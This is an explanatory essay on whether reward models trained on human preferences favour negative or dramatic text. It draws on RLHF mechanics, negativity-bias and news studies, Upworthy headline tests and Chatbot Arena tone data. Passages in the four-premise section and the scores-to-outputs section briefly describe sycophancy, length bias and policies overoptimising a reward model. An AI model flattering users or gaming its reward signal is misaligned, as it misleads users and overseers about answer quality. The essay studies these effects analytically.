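# Do reward models trained on human judgments inherit a preference for negativity and drama?

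## Reward models and the argument that they inherit a taste for bad news

A reward model is a program that estimates, as a single number, how much people would like a given answer to a question. Developers build it from a language model and train it on human choices between answers. They then use its scores to tune chatbots, making high-scoring answers more likely. They rely on a reward model because nobody can write down a formula for, say, a good reply to a worried parent. The chatbot may come to favour whatever the people who made the choices tended to favour.

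People also tend to react more strongly to negative information than to equally strong positive information, which psychologists call negativity bias. The raters whose choices train reward models presumably share this bias, so the models might learn to score alarming, quarrelsome or overwrought text above equally good calm text. This argument is hard to test because it depends on several steps and most of the available evidence bears on only one of them. No published study appears to have given reward models matched alarming and calm versions of the same information.

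### From choices to scores

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard procedure, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and teach it to answer questions by showing it good answers. They then collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they tune the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is one part of post-training, which covers all training after the base model. For mathematics and code, developers now also use rewards from programs that check the answers. Preference training mainly affects style and other qualities that are hard to measure, including emotional tone.

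Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a record of which one a rater chose. OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the pattern for collecting these pairs. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs, and the dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

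*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent and more open example. It released over 40,000 comparisons between answers from 17 language models. Three to five people judged each pair, rating one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other and explaining why in a sentence or two. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most closely and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. A filter like this may well remove pairs in which some annotators strongly prefer a dramatic answer and others strongly dislike it.

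Wang and colleagues had annotators rate each answer for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, wordiness and overall helpfulness. None of these scales covers emotion, so an annotator who finds an answer needlessly frightening has no obvious place to record it. The guidelines also tell annotators to skip any prompt that asks for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and give a question from someone feeling depressed or suicidal as an example. Calm and alarming answers would differ most on such prompts. Other datasets have different exclusions. As Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, developers generally write the guidelines and crowdworkers interpret them, and the crowdworkers' own leanings have more influence where the guidelines give no instruction.

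To turn the pairs into a reward model, engineers take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and attach one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the model until its numbers predict the raters' choices. The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

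The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores a calm answer 2.0 and an alarming one 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.69 that a rater prefers the calm answer. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.37 if the rater chose the calm answer and 1.17 if the rater chose the alarming one. In the second case, training then narrows the gap between the two scores.

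The same formula shows how a reward model would learn a mild human preference for alarming answers. If raters compare pairs of equally good answers and pick the more alarming one 60 times in 100, the score difference that best fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. A reward model that fitted those choices well would add roughly 0.41 to an answer's score for being alarming, even if no single rater felt strongly about it.

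Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter. Adding ten points to every score changes none of its predictions, so a score of 3 for a gloomy answer means nothing without the score of another answer to the same prompt. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, as a consequence, comparisons can reveal the weight of a feature in a simple linear reward model only if that feature differs between the two answers. If both answers in every pair were equally calm, the data would not determine how the reward model should score alarming text. The model would still give such text some score, but that score would have to come from something other than the raters.

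### From scores to outputs

In the last step the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. A reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a policy that chases it too hard ends up with text that scores highly and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a charge for straying:

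objective = average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the same model as it stood before this stage. The setting β controls how heavily training penalizes that movement. Lowering β lets the policy move further from where it began to increase its reward. The penalty is small for adopting a tone the reference model already uses fairly often, and large for one it almost never uses.

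Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with the reference model as the baseline. The shift in the policy's probabilities serves as the score, so a leaning in the pairs can still reach the outputs.

### Negative, intense, dramatic, alarming

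"A taste for bad news" combines several properties of text that can vary separately. Valence is how positive or negative a text is. Arousal is how emotionally intense it is, whether the emotion is positive or negative. Drama means conflict, threat, suspense or heightened emotion, and can occur in happy or sad texts. Alarm is narrower and means warning readers of a danger and pressing them to pay attention or act.

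| Text | Valence | Arousal | Drama | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She died in her sleep on Monday, aged 94." | Negative | Low | None | None |
| "We won! Last kick of the game, I'm still shaking!" | Positive | High | Some | None |
| A story in which a child vanishes in a storm and comes home safe | Positive by the end | High | High | None for the reader |
| "Your kitchen is full of hidden killers. Check it tonight." | Negative | High | High | High |
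| "Don't take these two medicines together. The combination can stop your breathing." | Negative | Low | Little | High |

Findings about one of these properties do not carry over to another. Counting negative words will identify the death notice but may miss the storm story, and measuring emotional intensity will group the football fan with the hidden killers. A reward model could in principle give higher scores to high-arousal text and lower scores to text with negative valence.

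The medicine warning shows that the more negative answer is sometimes the correct one. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take an opioid painkiller with a benzodiazepine sedative. One answer says plainly that the combination can be fatal, and the other is cheerful and leaves this out. A rater who picks the first is right, and a reward model should learn to do the same. The word "skew" is best reserved for a preference for a tone beyond what the facts or the request justify. Raters would show skew if, for instance, they regularly preferred answers that dwelt on rare catastrophes when the user had asked about two medicines that mix safely. The request matters as much as the facts, because a user who asks for a horror story should get a frightening one.

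*BiasReducer* (2026) similarly defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter answers that is independent of their quality. A skew in tone could also run in either direction, including towards cheerful answers. Tone is harder to separate from quality than length is. An editor can often cut a third of an answer without changing its substance, but removing the mention of danger from the medicine warning makes it a worse answer.

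### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case that reward models inherit a preference for negativity and drama has four premises:

1. People are drawn to negative and dramatic content.
2. That pull shows in the choices that developers use as training data.
3. The reward model learns it from those choices.
4. Tuning carries it into the text that the policy writes.

The first premise is a claim about human psychology, and experiments with news audiences bear on it most directly. The other three describe how a bias could pass from people to models, and they deserve to be taken seriously because other biases have already passed this way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects the evidence on two of them, a preference for length and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Longer answers are more common among chosen answers than rejected ones, reward models learn to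 treat length as a sign of quality, and tuning can then amplify a slight initial preference. For sycophancy, a match with the user's existing beliefs is one of the best predictors of which answer people prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) likewise found that human-chosen and rejected answers in widely used training data differed noticeably in surface features. The models it tested, which included reward models and language models acting as judges, preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time.

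Developers generally did not set out to reward length or flattery. Lambert observes that biases such as sycophancy reflect something in people that often falls outside the criteria given to labellers. Negativity bias could enter reward models the same way. But these precedents establish only that reward models can inherit an unstated preference from raters. The second premise concerns whether raters' choices show a negativity bias.

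#### Attention and judgment

The second premise is the weakest part of the argument, because what people pay attention to can differ from what they judge to be good. Training data can record attention, through what people click, share, watch or return to, or judgment, by asking people which answer is better. Someone may click on "Is your kettle poisoning you?", read to the end, and then say the article was rubbish. A model trained on the click would learn roughly the opposite of one trained on the verdict.

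Lambert reports a related distinction from development economics, between choice (what do I want?) and preference (is X better than Y?). Much of the intuitive support for the first premise concerns attention, whereas the preference pairs used in ordinary RLHF record judgments. Even if people can't look away from bad news, we need a further reason to think that raters will prefer alarming answers.

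Raters might favor bad news because an answer that lists more dangers can look more thorough, particularly to an annotator told to mark down missing information. Vivid writing may also hold the attention of someone who has already made dozens of comparisons that day. But a rater who has to justify each choice in writing can discount sensational language, and most people may find a reassuring, courteous reply more helpful. These are conjectures about raters, and they predict effects in opposite directions.

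Some data falls between careful judgments and records of attention. Chatbot companies collect thumbs up and thumbs down, and sometimes show a user two replies and ask which is better. These are formally judgments, but users have no training, follow no guidelines and need not give a reason, so first reactions may influence their answers more than they would a paid annotator's. Lambert mentions proxies closer to attention, such as how long someone views a page or whether they close the tab, and cautions against using them without asking how they interact with the setting they come from. The inheritance argument could hold for a system trained on such proxies but fail for one trained on careful comparisons.

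#### What the reward model adds, and what tuning passes on

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it is built on, not from its preference data as the third premise assumes. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma language models. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships, a medium-sized difference. The researchers then trained reward models on both families with identical data and settings. The difference appeared again and proved durable, and they traced it to the base models.

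A reward model that favours gloomy text may therefore have got that preference entirely from its base model, not its raters. Raters could also favour gloomy text without the reward model showing it, if the base model happened to offset their preference. Comparing reward models that share a base model but differ in their preference data would help separate the two influences. The four premises also leave out an indirect influence. Base models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, including news. If editors chose some of that writing because bad news sells, the audience's taste could slightly affect the reward model before any rater compared two answers.

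Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how the policy is tuned. A reward model can give dramatic text a higher score without making the policy's outputs more dramatic, if the penalty for moving away from the reference model is high or the policy seldom writes anything dramatic enough to get the higher score. If the penalty is low and the policy already writes dramatically some of the time, the same bonus could change much of its output.

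## What experiments on negativity bias and news value show

Most research on the first premise, that negative and dramatic content draws people in, supports it in some form. This research includes decades of work in psychology and a smaller body of studies on news audiences. But "draws people in" can mean that people notice the content, react to it physically, click on it or like it, and the evidence differs considerably between these meanings.

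### Noticing bad things and liking them

Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, divided negativity bias into four parts. One, potency, means that a bad event outweighs an equally large good one, so losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases. Another, steeper gradients, means that as events approach, dreaded ones get worse faster than welcome ones get better, though Rozin and Royzman thought the evidence for this was thin.

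Dominance means that a combination of good and bad things feels worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose losing $100 feels exactly as bad as winning $150 feels good. Someone who does both on the same day should feel neutral. If they feel worse, that is dominance. The paper opens with the example of a cockroach, which ruins a good meal by touching it, while no delicious food can make a plate of cockroaches appetizing.

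The remaining part, differentiation, is the claim that people distinguish bad things more finely than good ones. They have more words for unpleasant qualities than for pleasant ones, and more kinds of negative emotion than positive. Negative material may therefore give a writer more to say, which may be one reason an answer that lists more dangers could look more thorough to a rater.

Negativity bias is much better evidence about what people notice than about how they judge it. People can notice bad things first and still dislike them, as when a diner spots a cockroach in a meal and sends the meal back. Similarly, a rater with a strong negativity bias might mark down a whole answer because of one needlessly frightening sentence.

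Rozin and Royzman also acknowledged a large body of evidence for the opposite tendency, reviewed in the 1978 book *The Pollyanna Principle*. People use positive words more often than negative ones, report more good experiences than bad, and generally view the world favourably. Jerry Boucher and Charles Osgood proposed in 1969 that the leaning towards positive words is universal. Peter Dodds and colleagues found this leaning in 2015 across 24 collections of text in 10 languages, as Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025) note in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*.

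The two tendencies can coexist. The psychologist Guido Peeters and colleagues pointed out that bad events are rarer than good ones but more urgent, so it makes sense to expect the good while watching for the bad. John Cacioppo and collaborators added that people lean slightly positive about things that are close to neutral, and that negative feelings outweigh positive ones only when both are strong. Many of the questions people ask chatbots, such as those about spreadsheets or pasta sauce, are presumably close to neutral.

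### What editors choose

Newspapers print a lot of bad news, which seems to show that audiences want it. Journalism researchers use the term "news values" for the qualities that get an event reported. Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge published an influential list of hypothesised news values in 1965, as part of a study of foreign news in the Norwegian press. Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, tested a later list of their own on 711 lead stories that ten British newspapers ran in November 2014. They found bad news in 442 of the stories (62%) and good news in 137 (19%). A few stories counted as both, such as a report that Britain had barred an American "pick-up artist" who gave lessons in misogyny.

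Their 2001 list put conflict under bad news and unfolding drama under entertainment. After coding the 711 stories, they concluded that these categories were too broad. Their revised list of fifteen has separate entries for bad news (death, injury, defeat, loss), conflict (arguments, strikes, warfare), drama (escapes, searches, rescues, court cases) and good news (cures, wins, recoveries). A mountain rescue that ends well would count as both drama and good news.

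The 62% figure describes what editors printed, which depends only partly on what readers wanted. Harcup and O'Neill list many other influences, including deadlines, the cost of pursuing a story, ready-made press releases, the views of proprietors and luck. A study of published stories also leaves out the stories editors rejected, so it can't show whether editors favoured bad news or just received a lot of it. It also can't easily separate the choice of an event from the way a reporter wrote it up. The *Daily Express* led with bad news about 1.6 times as often as with good news, while for the *Daily Mirror* the ratio was nearly seven. Their readers may account for some of that gap, but the counts alone can't show how much.

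Studies that Harcup and O'Neill cite found that audience clicks affected which stories Dutch newspapers and American editors selected. Published news therefore reflects both the audience's taste and the newsroom's habits, in unknown proportions.

The two researchers also examined the 25 British news stories that people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2014. Entertainment appeared in 17 of them, bad news in 14 and good news in 5. Bad news was about as common among these stories as among the newspapers' lead stories, although 25 stories are too few to support much of a conclusion.

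### How the body reacts

Experiments can separate audiences' reactions from editors' choices, because the researcher decides what people see. Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, tested 1,156 people in 17 countries on six continents. Each participant watched seven BBC World News reports while wearing sensors on their fingers. Five were international, according to Warren (2019), in *People's responses to news clips suggest there is a greater market*, an article for the British Psychological Society. One showed a zoo releasing gorillas into the wild, and another covered a UN war crimes investigation. The other two came from the participant's own country, one good news and one bad.

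The sensors recorded skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, and heart rate variability, which the researchers treated as a sign of attention. On average, both were higher during negative reports than during positive ones.

Negative video had a small effect on skin conductance. In *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the original data, about 641,000 second-by-second readings. When the video was one standard deviation more negative, skin conductance rose by an extra 0.042 standard deviations from one second to the next (confidence interval 0.032 to 0.052). This estimate is for the start of a clip, and the effect weakened as the clip went on. The full statistical model, which also included time and story order, explained about 0.5% of the variation in the readings.

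People also varied a great deal. Most reacted more strongly as a clip became more negative, but Warren reports that many showed no change or a weaker response. The skin conductance effect reached statistical significance in only nine of the 17 countries. This is weak evidence that the other eight lack the bias, because countries averaged only 68 participants each, and a small effect can easily go undetected in a group of that size. Differences between countries explained little of the variation between individuals. MinnPost's *Worldwide, humans are more responsive to negative news, study suggests* (2019) notes as another limitation that all the clips were British-made. Local broadcasts might have produced different reactions.

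Dubèl and colleagues then repeated the skin conductance test on 97 people in the Netherlands, using two of the negative clips and two of the positive ones. The effect was in the same direction but less than half the size, at 0.019, and was not statistically significant. It also did not differ significantly from the original result, and combining the two datasets gave an estimate of 0.039. Together, the results suggest that negative news raises physiological arousal on average, but by too little to detect reliably in a study of a hundred people.

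The Dutch team also asked participants how they felt, which the original researchers had not done. On a nine-point arousal scale, participants rated the positive clips 6.45 on average and the negative ones 4.76. The positive clips included stories about gorillas and an 11-year-old film-maker, and the negative ones included a burning town and a food shortage. Participants still recognised the negative clips as bad news, and sensors above their eyebrows picked up more frowning during them. Their reported arousal was almost uncorrelated with their skin conductance (0.03).

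Reward models learn from what raters say they prefer. If sweat and stated feelings can show opposite reactions to the same clip, a physiological bias towards bad news is poor evidence of which answer a rater will say is better. The Dutch comparison rests on only four clips, however, and the gorilla footage may have been unusually exciting.

### Clicks on headlines

The best evidence that negative wording changes what people do comes from Upworthy, an American website known in the 2010s for headlines designed to spread. Its editors wrote several headlines for each story and showed them to different visitors at random to see which attracted the most clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 22,743 of these tests, whose roughly 105,000 variations were shown more than 370 million times and clicked about 5.7 million times. After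 they excluded tests that did not vary the headline, 12,448 tests remained, with 53,699 headlines and an average click rate of 1.39%.

All the headlines in a test were for the same story, so the comparison varied the wording while holding the news fixed. The researchers also registered their predictions and methods before they received the main data, which left them little room to search for a favorable result.

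The researchers counted positive and negative words in Upworthy headlines with a standard dictionary. For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so a 2.3% increase takes a click rate of 1% to 1.023%. Two other dictionaries gave similar results. Upworthy presented itself as a positive news outlet, so its visitors were unlikely to be looking for negative news. Its editors used slightly more positive words than negative ones, 2.83% of all words against 2.62%.

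Robertson and colleagues then used another dictionary to count words associated with four emotions. They had predicted that anger, fear and sadness would increase clicks and that joy would reduce them.

| Feature of the headline | Predicted effect on clicks | Change in the odds of a click, per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative words | Up | +1.5% |
| Positive words | Down | −0.8% |
| Sadness words | Up | +0.7% |
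| Anger words | Up | No clear effect |
| Fear words | Up | −0.7% |
| Joy words | Down | −0.9% |
| Length | None (included as a control) | About +4% |

Upworthy's visitors seem to have preferred sad headlines to frightening ones, which does not fit a taste for alarm. Sadness, which the researchers had classed as low in arousal, was the only one of the three negative emotions that increased clicks. Fear, the emotion closest to alarm, reduced them. Anger, which is also high in arousal, had no detectable effect, although the test was not precise enough to rule out a small one.

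In an exploratory analysis of 24 compound emotions, each made up of two basic ones, the researchers did find that outrage and disapproval went with higher click rates. Because they tested so many combinations, a few positive results are less persuasive than a confirmed preregistered prediction would be. Moral language, which often accompanies outrage, reduced clicks.

Counting words is also a crude way to measure emotion, and especially drama. "Pretty" was one of the most common positive words in the headlines, and a dictionary may well count it as positive even in "pretty awful". A headline can create suspense without any emotional words. One test compared four headlines for a story about a little girl and some cartoons of children. In the winner, which had a click rate of 1.10%, the writer guessed which child the girl would pick and felt crushed anyway. The loser, at 0.66%, promised something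 "Incredibly Troubling About The World We Live In". One test can't establish a general rule, but the gap is far larger than the effect of one negative word. Something besides negativity clearly matters a great deal, and it may be withheld information.

Headline length had a larger effect on clicks than any of the emotional measures, with longer headlines attracting more clicks. Raters and reward models also tend to favour longer answers. If a preference for negative wording exists in both settings, the preference for length may well be stronger and easier to find.

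A technical fault makes all of these figures less certain. According to *TEA-Time* (2026), a misconfigured web cache served one version of a headline at a time between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, instead of assigning each visitor a version at random. The maintainers of the Upworthy archive warned about the fault in 2024 and estimate that it affected about 22% of all tests. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) drops the flagged tests before using the data. The study by Robertson and colleagues covers January 2013 to April 2015 and came out before the warning, so it probably includes many of the affected tests.

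If one headline ran in the morning and the alternative ran at night, a difference between morning and night visitors could look like a difference between headlines. This would mostly add noise, unless negative headlines tended to run when people clicked more. The main result probably holds, but the smaller effects for particular emotions are less certain until someone checks them without the faulty months.

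### From click rates to choices

The 2.3% increase is relative, and the absolute effect is small. Across the full set of Upworthy tests, 370 million impressions produced 5.7 million clicks, a rate of about 1.54%. One more negative word would raise that to about 1.58%, or some 35 extra clicks per 100,000 impressions. The gain is about 32 in the filtered tests, where the average click rate is lower. *LOLA* (2024) reports that the average version in the archive received 3,569 impressions and 54 clicks, so an editor who added a negative word to a typical headline could expect about one more click.

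Reward models learn from choices between two answers, so it helps to put the effect in the same form. Suppose a reader must click on one of two headlines that differ by a single negative word, and chooses between them in proportion to their click rates:

P(negative headline wins) = 1.023 / (1.023 + 1) ≈ 0.506

The negative headline would win about 50.6% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a score difference of ln(1.023), or about 0.023. A 60–40 preference for alarming answers would make the difference about eighteen times as large.

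A lean of 50.6% is also very hard to detect. A researcher would need roughly 60,000 comparisons between pairs matched in every other respect to have an 80% chance of telling it apart from an even split. HelpSteer3-Preference contains fewer comparisons than that, and its answers differ in many ways besides tone. Raters could therefore have a preference of this size without anyone having noticed.

Larger differences in tone would have larger effects. If the effect of each negative word compounded, two headlines that differed by five such words would split about 53 to 47, but five words are a third of an average headline. Because the analysis used the proportion of negative words, one negative word in a headline would be equivalent to about 20 extra negative words in a 300-word answer. An answer with that many more negative words would still win only 50.6% of comparisons.

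This conversion shows the scale of the effect but should not be read as a forecast of what raters do. Each Upworthy visitor saw one version of a headline and usually ignored it, whereas a rater reads two answers in full and has to choose between them. Negative wording in a headline may also draw clicks by making readers curious about an article they have not yet seen. A rater has already read the complete answer, so that source of appeal may disappear.

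### Sharing and liking

The results are less consistent when people respond in public. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) examined 95,282 articles from the *Daily Mail*, the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the *New York Post*, along with the Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to them. Negative articles received 1.91 times as many shares, with 98% more on Facebook and 34% more on Twitter. The effect was stronger for articles about the political side that a newspaper's readers would tend to oppose. Sports articles showed no consistent pattern.

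That figure is much larger than Upworthy's 2.3%, but the two aren't directly comparable. The Upworthy figure is the effect of one word when the story stays the same, whereas Watson and colleagues compared whole articles about different events. They adjusted for the articles' characteristics and, in a further check, for topic, but a report of a massacre is both more negative and more important than a report of a flower show. Readers may have shared the bad news because it was important, which would also be a good reason to prefer the negative version of a chatbot's answer.

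Talaga and colleagues found nearly the opposite in about 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries between 2020 and 2024. Negative posts received about 15% fewer reactions, such as likes, and about 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no significant overall difference in shares. The gap was clearest for political news. About 13% of the posts were negative, compared with the 62% of British lead stories that contained bad news, though the two studies used different definitions.

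This finding depends heavily on statistical adjustment. In the raw data, the median negative post about non-political news had 107 reactions and the median non-negative one had 59. The deficit appears only once the model accounts for the outlet, the country and the date. The adjustment is reasonable, because a few huge outlets would otherwise dominate the results, but it leaves more doubt than a randomised test would. Facebook's ranking system adds to the doubt in both studies, because neither counts how many people saw each item. A negative post could have collected fewer likes because fewer users saw it, and a negative article could have collected more shares because Facebook promoted it.

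Earlier work was just as divided. Watson and colleagues cite research in which negative wording increased the spread of news organisations' tweets. But they also cite a Dutch study in which positivity predicted sharing better than negativity did, and an analysis of the *New York Times* in which positive articles were more likely to make the most-emailed list. Robertson and colleagues suggest that clicks and shares might differ because clicking is private, while people share with an audience in mind and want to look informed, loyal or kind. Fear and anger could therefore help a story spread without making people more eager to read it.

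Of these measures, a like is probably the closest to a rater's choice, since both usually express approval of something the person has already seen. Negative news did worst on likes. However, people may like a post less because it reports something sad, whereas a rater can approve of an answer that contains unwelcome facts. The news research therefore supports a modest version of the first premise. Negative wording attracts slightly more clicks, and negative news produces slightly stronger physical reactions on average, but neither finding gives much reason to expect that people comparing two finished answers will prefer the more alarming one.

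## What raters reward in chatbot answers

People who compare two chatbot answers usually prefer the friendlier one. The best-known collection of such comparisons contains one result in favour of very harsh answers, but it probably reflects users who asked the chatbot to insult them. The preference for friendliness is evidence against the second premise, that people's attraction to negative content shows in the choices developers use as training data. The evidence is weaker than it might seem, though, because most of it concerns the chatbot's tone and little of it concerns how bad the news is.

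### Tone and votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous language models. Users vote for one answer, declare a tie or reject both, and the site then reveals which models wrote the answers. The site uses the votes to rank models publicly, and some developers also train models on the votes.

The league table uses the Bradley-Terry model to give each chatbot a strength. A chatbot can win votes through presentation as well as substance, so Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula:

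P(A beats B) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + weight × style difference)

The style difference for length is the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Headings, bold text and lists each have their own weight. Li and colleagues found that length mattered most by far.

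In April 2025, Arena, the company that runs the site, added emoji and emotional tone to the regression. It used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the chatbot's side of each conversation on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Positive tone also had a strong effect when tone and emoji were the only style features in the regression, but without a control for length, that effect could be partly due to longer answers.

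Meta released a different version of Maverick to the public than the experimental one. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) gave the public version the prompts that the experimental version had answered on the site, and had a language model compare the responses. The experimental version's response was longer and more enthusiastic in nearly every pair. A developer who wanted votes would have had good reason to encourage both traits.

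The labels describe the chatbot's manner. Arena told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject of the conversation was positive or negative. A chatbot that gently explained a cancer diagnosis and offered to help with the next steps would probably get a positive label. One that sneered at a user for worrying about a harmless mole would get a negative label, even though the news was good. Voters could therefore strongly prefer bad news without it showing in these figures.

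### Why very harsh answers beat neutral ones

Arena also calculated that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Answers with a very negative tone beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65%.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 64% win rate corresponds to a score difference of ln(64/36), or 0.58. Win rates of 78%, 54% and 65% correspond to differences of 1.27, 0.16 and 0.62. The tones have the following scores when neutral is set to zero.

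| Tone label | What Gemini looked for | Score relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | Excitement, strong encouragement, great cheer | +0.58 |
| Positive | Friendliness, support, slight cheer | Above 0 |
| Neutral | Calm, factual language with little emotion | 0 |
| Negative | Mild criticism, frustration or dismissiveness | −0.46 to −0.69 |
| Very negative | Anger, sarcasm, strong criticism or dismissal | +0.16 |

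The score for negative answers is a range because two ways of calculating it give different results. Very positive answers lead negative ones by 1.27 and neutral ones by 0.58, which puts neutral answers 0.69 ahead of negative ones, a win rate of about 67%. Very negative answers lead negative ones by 0.62 and neutral ones by 0.16, which puts neutral answers only 0.46 ahead, a win rate of about 61%. If each tone had one fixed appeal, the two results would match. The mismatch could be chance, or different pairings of tones may tend to come from different kinds of prompt.

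Very negative answers score higher than neutral ones and much higher than mildly negative ones, so preference does not rise steadily with valence. Arena takes this as evidence that voters like emotional expression, whether positive or negative, and find dry answers disengaged. That would be a preference for arousal rather than negativity. Very positive answers still score 0.42 higher than very negative ones.

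A preference for expressive answers does not fully explain the numbers either. Suppose voters give a bonus for intensity in either direction, plus a fixed amount for each step towards the positive end of the scale. Very positive and very negative answers would get the same bonus, so the 0.42 gap between them would have to come from the four steps that separate them, at about 0.1 a step. Positive and negative answers would also get equal bonuses, so the two steps between them would make a difference of 0.21. Since negative answers score −0.46 at best, positive ones would score about −0.25 at best and lose to neutral. In fact they beat neutral, so something must be raising the scores of very negative answers in particular.

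Arena suggests that very negative answers do well because of users who type "Roast me" or "Make fun of me". These users want real venom, and mild rudeness doesn't satisfy them, which would explain why very negative answers beat negative ones so easily. A polite refusal would probably be labeled neutral, and voters dislike refusals. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning on Chatbot Arena by 31 percentage points.

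A minority of such prompts could be enough to produce the 54%. Suppose, as an invented example, that very negative answers won 90% of the time when the user had asked for a roast and 40% of the time otherwise. They would win 54% overall if roasts made up just 28% of the pairings between very negative and neutral answers. Raters who generally dislike harshness could therefore appear to prefer it slightly.

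A result from Findeis and colleagues fits this account. In a sample of 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, a language model judged one answer more offensive than the other in only 70, and voters chose the more offensive answer in about 87% of those. Offensive answers probably appear mainly when someone has requested them and the alternative is a refusal or a lecture. Voters probably preferred them for that reason, rather than because they like being offended at random.

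All of this evidence is observational, since nobody rewrote an answer in a different tone and showed voters both versions. Arena acknowledges that better answers may also tend to sound more positive, in which case some of the reward for cheerfulness would be a reward for quality. The win rates are especially vulnerable to this problem because, unlike the regression, they are not adjusted for length or for which chatbot wrote the answer.

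### Allowing for what the user asked

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) comes closer to testing the roast explanation. It uses 85,257 comparisons from the site, made in mid-2024 and mid-2025, to estimate how an answer's tone affects votes, controlling for length, formatting, readability and the model that wrote the answer. A language model labelled each answer positive, neutral or negative. Only about 2% were labelled negative, which covered critical or emotionally intense replies, such as telling a user that something is a terrible idea.

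Caoui estimates that a negative tone lowers an answer's score by 0.34, with a standard error of 0.09, when tastes can vary both from voter to voter and with the content of the prompt. A neutral answer would then beat an otherwise identical negative one about 58% of the time. When Caoui instead assumed that people want the same tone whatever they ask, the effect was only −0.02, with a standard error of 0.05. Letting tastes vary by voter but not by prompt barely changed that estimate.

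The most likely reason for the change is that chatbots are negative mostly when users want them to be. Averaging over all prompts mixes cases where negativity is welcome with cases where it isn't, and their effects roughly cancel out. The usual dislike of negativity appears once the estimate accounts for the prompt.

In the same analysis, the advantage of a positive tone over a neutral one shrank from 0.18 to 0.05, which corresponds to a win rate of only 51%. For coding questions, the advantage was negligible or slightly negative. Caoui's positive category is broader than Arena's very positive one, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that cheerfulness alone helps less than the 64% win rate implies.

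Voters' tastes also differed. Caoui assumed that tastes follow a bell curve, and the estimated spread implies that about 45% of voters would prefer a neutral tone to a positive one on a typical prompt. About a fifth would prefer a negative tone to a neutral one. These shares are rough because the spread is hard to estimate, especially for negative answers. The voters are also an unusual group, since the site attracts researchers, engineers and enthusiasts, and about a fifth of its English-language prompts concern mathematics or code.

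### A weak signal in Anthropic's training data

Chatbot Arena began as a way to rank models, but Anthropic released HH-RLHF in 2022 as training data. "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless", the two qualities Anthropic wanted in its assistant. The dataset contains about 169,000 pairs of conversations in which a person preferred one final reply to the other.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, measured how the chosen and rejected versions differed. The chosen versions averaged 16 characters longer, or about three words. They more often had a joyful or loving tone and slightly less often an angry one, while the rejected versions were more likely to score high for toxicity. All these differences were small. The correlation with being chosen was about 0.017 for positive sentiment and −0.007, effectively zero, for polite phrases.

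Most of the sentiment scores were near one extreme or the other. If half the texts had been wholly positive and half wholly negative, a correlation of 0.017 would mean that people chose the positive ones just under 51% of the time. This preference is about as small as the effect of one negative word in an Upworthy headline, but it favors positive text.

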